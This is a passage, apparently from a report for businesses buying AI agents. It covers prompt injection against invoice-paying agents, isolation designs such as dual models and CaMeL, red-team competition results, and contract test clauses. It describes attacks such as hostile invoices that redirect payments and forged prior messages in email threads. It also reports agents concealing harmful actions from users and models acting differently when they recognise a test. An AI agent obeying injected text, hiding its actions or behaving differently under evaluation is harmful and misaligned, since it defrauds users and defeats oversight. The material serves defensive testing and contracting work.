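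Security guides can bind the customer more firmly than the vendor. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that in June the company extended its requirement to follow technical documentation to customers of every service with AI on Azure, its cloud platform. If that documentation calls for human approval of payments and the buyer has switched approval off, Microsoft can argue that the buyer broke the contract. Microsoft can also revise the documentation. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, notes that the June changes also moved the terms for models from several other developers to a documentation page, which Microsoft can change without an entry in its monthly log.

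Audit reports are among the few items in this group that a customer can demand. OpenAI's May 2025 contract entitles the customer to the latest independent report once a year, on written request. Anthropic offers SOC 2 reports through an online compliance centre. Neither company's reports are likely to show how the agent responds to an invoice containing malicious instructions. A bug bounty gives the buyer no rights, because the vendor makes its promise to whoever finds the flaw.

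A buyer that relies on a sentence in a system card or guide should copy it into the order form, with the date and model version. OpenAI's May 2025 contract ranks the order form above every other document in the agreement, and a specific promise there avoids an argument about what "documentation" means.

### Where the buyers' reply is strong

The buyer cannot inspect or retrain a hosted model, and OpenAI and Microsoft both prohibit customers from trying to discover the underlying components of their systems. Even testing carries some contractual risk. OpenAI's customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Microsoft's may not seek unauthorised access by evading the restrictions in its standing instructions. A company that tests its own agent with hostile invoices is trying to get past the agent's defences, so it should get the vendor's written permission first.

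The vendor can also change the product after the buyer has signed. Microsoft keeps the contract terms fixed during a subscription, apart from terms for new features, but may make "commercially reasonable changes" to the service itself. OpenAI promises notice of an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality", after which the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the invoice agent faster but more vulnerable to prompt injection would not obviously reduce its functionality. The terms can also change by renewal. Microsoft revised its wording on responsible use of AI services four times between May and November 2026, so a buyer should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

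The argument from control is weakest when the vendor configures the agent. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft extended a warranty disclaimer from free consulting work to paid work, for customers without a separate services agreement. If a customer pays Microsoft's consultants to set the invoice agent's permissions under those terms, the customer carries the risk of the consultants' choices.

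Vendors also make broader promises when it suits them. OpenAI and Microsoft both defend business customers against claims that AI output infringes copyright, and under the May 2025 contract OpenAI's liability for this has no cap. That risk was also hard to price with confidence, but the vendors made it manageable by attaching conditions, chiefly that the customer leaves the safety filters on. Microsoft also requires customers to apply a published list of mitigations when they configure certain products themselves.

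A vendor could offer similar cover for prompt injection, provided the buyer pays only confirmed accounts and keeps human approval for new ones. The comparison is imperfect because fraudsters adapt to defences and can strike many customers within days, while copyright claims arrive slowly and the vendor's lawyers can manage them. But a buyer that met those conditions would have few losses to claim, so the vendor should be able to afford the promise. It would be most useful in the remaining cases, such as when the agent found a way to pay an unconfirmed account.

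The vendor and its suppliers can train the model to resist known attacks, ship the agent with payment approval switched on and improve every customer's defences after one reports a new attack. The buyer can keep bank details out of the agent's reach, limit the size of each payment and have someone phone any supplier whose bank account has changed. Clifford Chance criticises suppliers' terms, but it also advises companies with weak contractual protection to keep high-stakes decisions away from their agents and require human review of material ones. It expects suppliers to offer better commitments as more companies adopt agents, which is what happened when hosted software was new.

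Neither side can rule out an attack that works on the day it first appears, but they can share more of what they know about the risks. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers often don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks emerge only when components from different companies work together. The vendor of the invoice agent could disclose, under a confidentiality agreement, which attacks have worked on its product and which settings it assumed in its own tests. In return, the buyer could say how much the agent may pay and to whom, so that the vendor can warn the buyer when a broad permission makes a known weakness more dangerous.

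## The security engineers' case for limiting what the agent can do

Many security engineers expect a hostile email to fool the invoice agent sooner or later, so they want the buyer's contract to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

According to David C, a successful injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. A buyer can therefore ask whether it would let anyone who emails the accounts department edit bank details and release $100,000. He wants developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies a fixed rule whatever the model produces. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger isn't allowed to release payments, so a model reading the stranger's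 email shouldn't be either. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### How permanent the weakness is

David C argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because a language model, unlike a database, does not separate instructions from data. Training the model to prefer the operator's instructions does not add that separation, and attackers can rephrase an attack endlessly. If that is right, developers can make successful attacks rarer but cannot eliminate them.

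His premises describe only current models, though, so his argument shows that the weakness persists in them but not that it is permanent. Someone might one day build a model that processes instructions and data separately, and he himself says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated".

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make an argument that does not depend on how the model is built. They point out that some attacks contain no instruction. For example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether that statement is true, which the agent cannot tell from the text.

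The invoice agent can illustrate their proof. A real supplier might change banks and email its new details, or a fraudster might send exactly the same email. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it must accept the new details with the same probability, *p*. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability *p* and rejects the real supplier's details with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, an agent that accepts only 10% of such forgeries also rejects 90% of the identical emails from real suppliers.

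The proof is sound, but it applies to any decision-maker. A human clerk who had only the email and no telephone would face the same odds. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check removes the ambiguity, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that such look-alike cases arise in every deployment. For new bank details, a call to the number already on file is usually enough. They also argue, informally, that attackers can invent new claims endlessly, while each method of checking covers only some of them. That seems right for an assistant with a broad job, but a buyer whose agent has a narrow job can list the claims that matter and refuse to let the agent act on any it cannot check.

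Their experiments suggest how badly an agent can perform without such checks. One model repeatedly rewrote emails to get an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, while the original emails had worked in under 1%. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it further down the thread, which the assistant treated as genuine. The same emails, unchanged, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4. The set-up favoured the attacking model. The assistant's standing instructions told it to send messages without asking whenever it judged this appropriate, and the attacking model could read those instructions and try up to 45 emails per scenario. But its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

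No complete fix for prompt injection exists today, so a buyer signing a two-year contract has to decide now what the agent may access. The buyer can do this without settling whether the weakness is permanent.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They ask what narrower agents could do safely, and describe six design patterns that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

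In the strictest pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. This could suit a customer-service chatbot that sends people links to their orders, but not an invoice agent, which has to read invoices.

A looser pattern has the model commit to a plan before it opens any outside content. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email a particular address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can change what the email contains. This gap is serious for invoices, because an agent that plans to read an invoice and pay the account shown on it can follow the plan perfectly and still pay a fraudster.

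Willison's "dual LLM" pattern uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, such as "amount", and the privileged model can specify where the amount should go without seeing it. A variant for batches of documents gives each file its own isolated model, which may answer only whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file could cause its model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it could not affect how any other file is treated.

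CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this separation further. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentDyn* that it turns the user's request into a fixed program and runs it under strict controls on where information may flow. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks this before a tool uses the value. If a rule barred taking a payee's account number from an email, the fraudster's number would not reach the payment tool, however persuasive the invoice.

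Text that leaves the company is harder to control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model that drafts a reply may hide confidential data in it, for instance in non-printing characters. The model can do this only if it has been given confidential data, so the designer also has to restrict what it can read.

### Limiting combinations and checking each action

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent may have at most two of them within one session. If it needs all three, it must have supervision, either by a person or through some other reliable check.

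The invoice agent has all three. The buyer could accept invoices only from known senders, but a fraudster who had broken into a supplier's mailbox could still reach the agent. The buyer could cut off the agent's access to the ledger and the bank, but then it could do little more than sort mail. Or the buyer could let the agent read emails and the ledger but have a person approve every payment and reply.

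Meta gives worked examples but no test results. It warns that people may approve requests blindly and that some background jobs will be hard to fit within the rule. Applying the rule session by session creates another difficulty. If one session saves a supplier's comment in a file and a later session with payment powers opens that file, the buyer still has to treat the comment as untrusted text, even though it now comes from the company's own storage.

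*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking every action an agent takes against formal rules before it runs. The parties write these rules in a language a computer can check, as conditions that must hold at all times. The agent must submit each tool call with a mathematical proof that the call keeps to those conditions, however the outside world responds. A gatekeeper program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a trip may spend up to €2,000 and may send a passport only to the consulate. An injected email tells it to send the passport to another address. No valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock blocks it without having to recognise the email as an attack.

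This gives the agent more freedom than a list of permitted actions would. It can choose how to divide the €2,000 among hotels, as long as it proves each time that the total stays within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, and a computer has checked the proofs. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the Airlock's software and how accurately the parties have described the tools. If a contract allows payments only to suppliers on an approved list, and a fraudster has got onto the list, a valid proof will still allow a payment to the fraudster.

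They have not yet measured how many tasks an agent completes under this scheme or how long it takes to find the proofs. They say that any evaluation must count rejected calls, so that a system that refuses everything cannot look successful. The invoice agent probably doesn't need proofs. Its main conditions are that the payee is on the list and the amount is within a limit, and a few lines of ordinary software can check both.

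### The invoice agent rebuilt

The dual-model pattern, together with a rule about where account numbers may come from, would substantially change how the invoice agent works. A reader model with no tools and no access to the ledger would open each incoming email. It would fill in a form with the supplier number, order number, invoice number, amount and date, and ordinary software would reject any entry in the wrong format. The form would have no space for comments, because a comment could pass instructions to another model or mislead the clerk.

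A separate program compares the form with the ledger. It checks that the order exists and belongs to that supplier, that the goods have arrived, that the amount does not exceed what the company still owes on the order, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. If everything matches, it sends the supplier number, invoice number and amount to a payment service. The payment service looks up the account in the company's own file of confirmed bank details. If a supplier says it has changed banks, a clerk phones the number already on file.

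Suppose the hostile invoice arrives with its hidden instruction to change the bank details. The model that reads it may well try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for editing bank details, and its form has no field for an account number. If the email names a real supplier and an open order, the worst likely result is that the company pays that supplier too much or too early, and it can usually get the money back. The model cannot reveal another supplier's prices because it was never given them, and the system answers suppliers only with fixed messages.

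A criminal could still steal from the company by persuading an employee to confirm a false account or approve a false order, as was possible before the company bought an agent. The rebuilt system is also less of an agent than the original, because its steps are always the same. A programmer can write the plan once, and no model has to choose the next step.

### Turning the design into a clause

The central clause might state that no process that reads content from outside the buyer's organisation may hold payment credentials or be able to edit suppliers' bank details. This is an outcome duty, but it concerns how the vendor builds the system rather than what attackers manage to do. The buyer can check on any given day whether the vendor complies, without waiting for an incident. The vendor can also work out the cost in advance, which removes its main objection to outcome duties.

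The clause as written has a loophole, because a reader with no credentials could still send the instruction "pay this account" to a payment agent that has them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The contract therefore has to specify what the payment service will accept, and from whom. It should also define outside content to include attachments, bank transfer descriptions, and any summary or other output a model produces from such material.

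| Clause | How the buyer can check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No process that reads outside content holds payment credentials or can edit bank details | List the permissions of the account under which each process runs | The reader passes on a false amount |
| The payment service accepts only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount | Send it a request that includes an account number and confirm that it refuses | The company pays a real supplier for the wrong invoice |
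| Account numbers come only from the buyer's file of confirmed details | Trace a sample of payments back to the file | An employee confirms a false account |
| The system answers outsiders only with fixed messages | Send an invoice that asks for another supplier's prices and read the reply | A message contains a figure the reader got wrong |

The buyer can also test these clauses without writing an attack that fools the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as though the model had already followed the injected instructions, to see whether the surrounding software would stop it. A buyer could do the same by sending the payment service a forbidden request under the reader's identity. The result does not depend on how well the current model resists prompt injection, so the test still works if the vendor replaces the model. However, it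 covers only the routes the buyer tries, and a forbidden request may fail for an unrelated reason. In *Bounded Agents*, some inserted calls failed even with no defence in place because the data they needed was missing. The buyer should therefore repeat the request in a test copy with the control switched off, to confirm that it would otherwise have worked.

The buyer can most easily check the systems it runs itself, because it issues the credentials for its own bank and ledger. For the parts the vendor hosts, the buyer needs an architecture description attached to the contract, an auditor's confirmation that the description is accurate, and notice before the vendor changes which process reads what. In return, the vendor can reasonably ask not to be held responsible for the result if the buyer undoes the separation by connecting its mailbox straight to the payment service.

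### How much usefulness the limits remove

An obvious objection is that such limits leave an agent unable to do much, and some test results support this. Several come from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and office chat. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that an undefended agent running on GPT-4o mini completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, and that 30.7% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of the tasks.

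Li and colleagues built a harder test, AgentDyn, with 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way, for example because a website has emailed it a login code. CaMeL completed none of these tasks on any of the four models in their main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that did nothing would have achieved the same scores.

Less rigid designs left the agent more useful. Progent sets rules for which tools the agent may use and updates them as the work proceeds. DRIFT makes a plan at the start and has a model judge whether later departures from it are acceptable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence.

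| Design | Test and model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 30.0%, against 63.5% undefended | 0%, against 30.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 0%, against 53.3% | 0%, against 37.8% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 6.7%, against 53.3% | 1.7%, against 37.8% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 30.0%, against 53.3% | 0.8%, against 37.8% |
| Progent | AgentDojo with adaptive attacks, GPT-4o mini | At most 7 percentage points lost | 7.7%, against 52.4% |
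| DRIFT | AgentDojo with adaptive attacks, GPT-4o mini | 18 percentage points lost | 6.4%, against 52.4% |

These figures depend a good deal on who did the testing. In its developers' own evaluation, *DRIFT* (2025) did not reduce GPT-4o mini's performance on AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel tasks. Ma and colleagues tested the same model on the same three groups of tasks and found the 18-point loss. That is a reason for caution about *AgentSys*, whose developers report that their way of isolating subtasks slightly increased the number of tasks completed. They attribute the gain to keeping the main agent's working memory short, which is plausible, but a buyer should want an outside test.

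The worst results are weak evidence about agents that pay invoices. Every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to change its plan, but Li and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask were failing to finish. An invoice agent follows much the same steps every time and can pass an odd case to a clerk. The losses are a much more serious objection for a general assistant that books travel, answers email and manages files.

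The tasks that suffer most under limits on what an agent can do tend to be dangerous ones. A buyer that wants an agent to follow any instruction it finds in a document is asking for something very close to prompt injection. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the agent's actions depended on outside content. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o mini, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, and no more than 64% of the time when the user had named the action. The defences Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading on the vaguest tasks, which blocks both the attacker and the user.

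Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise a subtler form of the objection. If a design cuts off all dependence on outside content, the agent will ignore a real approval that arrives by email. The rebuilt invoice system sends such an approval to a clerk, which takes staff time. If the company receives 10,000 invoices a year and 500 of them need a clerk for 15 minutes each, that is 125 hours of work, a modest amount for closing off the simplest way to lose $88,000. But a company with untidy purchase orders might have to send half its invoices to a clerk, which would take 1,250 hours and could make the agent pointless. The buyer can estimate this work before signing by running last year's invoices through the proposed design and counting the ones that need a person.

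## What a prompt-injection test can show a buyer

A buyer can check a fixed limit, such as a payment service that refuses account numbers, by sending it one forbidden request. Checking how a language model responds to hostile text is harder, because the same wording may fail on one run and work on the next. A tester therefore has to make many attempts and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Vendors present low rates as evidence that an agent is safe to connect, and buyers' lawyers want contracts to require the tests. However, it is uncertain whether a low rate predicts what will happen in the buyer's own mailbox.

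### How a test is built

A prompt-injection test consists of scenarios. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes how they work. The tester gives an agent a legitimate task, plants an attack in data the agent will read while doing it, and records whether the agent completes the attacker's task. The invoice agent's task might be to process the morning's post, using the mailbox, ledger and payment service. The attacker might put instructions in a PDF attached to an email to make the agent pay an account that is not on file. The tester also decides how many attempts to make and what counts as a success.

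*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents running on 13 models. The attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 16.2% of the time when it worked through the screen and 8.9% when it called tools. A vendor's attack success rate for a coding assistant is therefore poor evidence about an agent that logs in to suppliers' websites and clicks through them.

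An attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. CAISI tested five goals, ranging from emailing a stranger an innocuous message to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was well above that for some goals and well below it for others. An average like this can improve because the agent stops sending innocuous emails, even if it remains just as vulnerable to the more harmful attacks.

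The success rate a test reports depends on how attacks are scored, which is easy to overlook. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts and concealed it in 24% to 46% of those cases. The headline rate of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore corresponds to a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. For a buyer, a harmful action such as paying a fraudster matters much more than whether the agent disclosed it. Participants could also try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes come to 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. An organiser could honestly publish either figure.

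A test of the invoice agent should be scored from the ledger and payment records, because the agent's own report may be wrong. The parties also have to decide how to count a false payment that the agent prepares and leaves for approval, as the banking assistant tested by Zhou and colleagues did. A buyer whose clerks approve hundreds of payments a day may want to count that as a failure.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an "isolated-variable" method from a study of 14 models. The method changes one thing at a time, so a buyer comparing two models should keep the standing instructions, tools, emails and scoring the same for both. Otherwise the buyer will not know whether the better rate came from the model or from an easier test.

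### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The cheapest test runs a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to repeat, and it catches updates that reopen old weaknesses. But developers can train a model against published attacks, and criminals can write new ones. An adaptive test, in which the attacker revises the attack after each response, is harder to pass.

CAISI measured the difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best-performing models on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. Its staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model using a random subset of the tasks, then tested the attacks on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about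 the victim's systems.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to extract forbidden content. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| What the attackers faced | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
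|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office work (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Two defences that emphasise trusted text (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| An email assistant (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Under 1% | 96.7% |

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, chose whichever method looked most promising against each defence, and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. An ordinary fraudster might be much less successful. But the developers' own tests had missed weaknesses that an attacker could find by adapting existing methods, and a vendor's test can miss them in the same way.

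A fixed list of attacks can also miss a difference between two models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. Neither model sent an unauthorised email in response to 4,300 attacks that people had written for a public challenge. They then tried ordinary-looking business emails that claimed prior approval, when the user had asked only for a summary. The original model sent a reply 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. A buyer who had seen only the results from the public challenge would have thought the two equally safe, and might have picked SecAlign for its extra training. SecAlign also flagged only 55% of the hostile emails in the public challenge, against 90% for the original, so a test should count warnings as well as actions.

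### What the public competitions found

In a red-teaming competition, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran one for a month in spring 2025, with prizes worth $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on agents running on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Indirect attacks are the main danger for an agent that reads strangers' invoices.

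The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the rate for most models approached 100%. Because the attacks had already worked on some model, these rates are much higher than a new attacker could expect. They are a fair guide to what a criminal could do with a stolen or purchased collection of attacks.

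Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later competition, which produced rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It required concealment in most scenarios, used different tasks and counted every private attempt in the denominator, so the difference from the 2025 figures is not a measure of progress.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model, but stresses that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The ranking stayed much the same throughout the contest and largely held when the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was then closer to the rest. Buyers can therefore rely on such results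 more for choosing between models than for estimating their losses.

Vendors can fairly object that these contests make attacks too easy. Participants saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they had to provoke, and got an immediate response, while a fraudster who emails the invoice agent usually has none of these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. They add that even a low rate is a serious risk for an agent that processes thousands of outside items a day.

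### The newest vendor figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports some of the lowest published attack success rates. Gray Swan tested the model using 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked across several models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. At fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1% after fifteen attempts. No attack on its tool use succeeded.

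These attacks were not written for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because a model usually does worse against attacks tailored to it. This makes the comparison between developers fairer, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would do against someone who had spent a week tailoring attacks to it. The test also ran without the additional prompt-injection protections that Anthropic puts in many of its products, so those products might do better.

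A buyer who thinks it has tested one model may have tested a mixture of two. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter intervenes. This happened in roughly half the runs in the coding scenarios, although the attack rate was about the same for both models.

In OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). OpenAI and the developer of Fable 5.1 used different tests, so their results don't show that GPT-6 Sol is nearly 30 times as easy to hijack as Fable 5.1.

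PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures attacks on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if the claim is right, a buyer who had seen only the other benchmarks would have had no evidence that the model could fail.

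The vendor also decides which results to emphasise. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises an earlier card for reporting quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. A contract can require the vendor to report such declines directly to the buyer.

### What a clean result proves

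If a tester makes 300 attempts on the invoice agent and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that one outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts when none has succeeded.

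Small tests prove very little by this standard. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the online shop's agent resisted all 36 runs, but its true failure rate could still have been as high as 8%. For the banking scenario, with no payments in 12 runs, the rate could have been as high as 22%.

A low success rate per attempt can also give an attacker a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Sending 200 hostile emails a year takes fewer than one per working day. The clean test of 300 attempts could not rule out a success rate of about 1%, which would raise the attacker's chance to about 86%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 11,700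 attempts without a success.

A strict threshold will sometimes fail a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. The contract should therefore allow a repeat test after the vendor has fixed the weakness, but require the vendor to report every run. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If the vendor may run the test ten times and show the buyer only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to almost 40%.

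### Why real attempts are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but a persistent attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. The attacker can also reuse an attack that works. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded once against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the same model. The 0.5% rate therefore doesn't describe the risk from someone who has already found a working attack.

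An attack discovered against one product can also work on others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This supports the vendors' worry about many losses at once.

Attempts within a test can also depend on one another. A tester that runs ten attacks 30 times each can report 300 attempts. But if each attack either works reliably or fails reliably, those attempts give only ten independent results. Even if none succeeds, the success rate among similar attacks could be as high as 26%. A test report should state the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs.

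Dependence between attempts can also make the simple sum too pessimistic. CAISI repeated its attacks for the five goals 25 times and found that average success rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance, success would have been almost certain after 25 attempts. The attacks must have failed nearly every time on some combinations of task and goal, so repeating them further would have helped the attacker little. In the 2026 competition, successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, with a few bursts after participants found attacks they could reuse. It is reassuring that the crowd as a whole did not become steadily better at breaking the models, but it did not run out of successful attacks either.

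The rule of three is still useful if the parties understand that it bounds the success rate only of attacks like those the tester tried. It gives no bound for an attack nobody has thought of, however many attempts fail. For that risk, the buyer has to rely on limits to what the agent can do.

### Whether the agent behaves the same in use

A test of the vendor's standard set-up may show little about the buyer's own. The buyer may have allowed the agent to send routine replies without confirmation, connected an old archive of contracts or switched off an approval step. An attack that was harmless in the vendor's test could then succeed. The buyer's set-up may also be safer than the one tested, for example if its payment service blocks most of what the tester achieved.

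The model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it takes more care when an invoice looks staged, the test will make it look safer than it is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which investigators examined the model's internal workings in transcripts of behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Those were general behaviour tests rather than injection tests, and a model might well treat a suspicious invoice the same way wherever it appears. Testers can reduce the risk by copying real invoices and supplier names, and by mixing hostile messages into a day's ordinary post.

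### A test clause

Mayer Brown considers a single successful test insufficient because an agent's output varies from run to run. It suggests acceptance testing on an agreed set of cases, with statistical thresholds for accuracy and speed, which is close to the clause a buyer needs. For prompt injection, the parties should agree on the method and goals, but the vendor should not see the attacks until the test is over. A vendor that has the list in advance can fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

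| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The tester shall use the buyer's standing instructions, tools, permissions and approval steps, in a separate copy of the buyer's systems. |
| Independent tester | The buyer shall choose the tester from a list both parties have approved. The tester's fee shall not depend on the result. |
| Adaptive attempts | The tester shall spend at least 40 hours revising attacks in response to the agent's defences, then run the strongest on invoices it did not use to develop them. |
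| Threshold | The agent passes if it meets the limit for each of the attacker's goals. A good result on one goal shall not offset a failure on another. |
| Retesting | The vendor shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, a fallback model, the standing instructions, the tools or the filters. The buyer may withhold payment access from the changed agent until it passes. |
| Disclosure | The vendor shall give the buyer the results of every run, including abandoned ones, with the date, version, safeguards in use and number of different attacks. |
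| Remedy | After a failure, the vendor shall fix the weakness and pay for a new test within 30 days. Until the agent passes, it loses the permission the attack used and the buyer pays a reduced fee. After two failures, the buyer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees. |

The 40 hours are a starting point for negotiation. The tester should record how long the first successful attack took to find, because an agent compromised in ten minutes poses a different risk from one compromised on the last afternoon. Holding back some tasks, as CAISI does, lets the tester adapt the attack freely and still measure how well the finished version works on new invoices.

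Thresholds should depend on the harm. For the invoice agent, the parties might agree on these:

| Attacker's goal | Attempts | Successes allowed | Rate that a pass rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an unconfirmed account or change bank details | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% or more |
| Send an outsider another supplier's prices | 300 | 0 | 1% or more |
| Give an invoice the wrong category | 300 | 5 | About 3.5% or more |

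The confidence figures are valid only if the attempts are independent, so the tester should spread the attempts across many different attacks. If ordinary software already prevents the agent from paying an unconfirmed account, the buyer can test that software directly and use the 3,000 attempts for something else. The tester should also include ordinary invoices in the same test, because otherwise an agent that refuses every invoice would pass.

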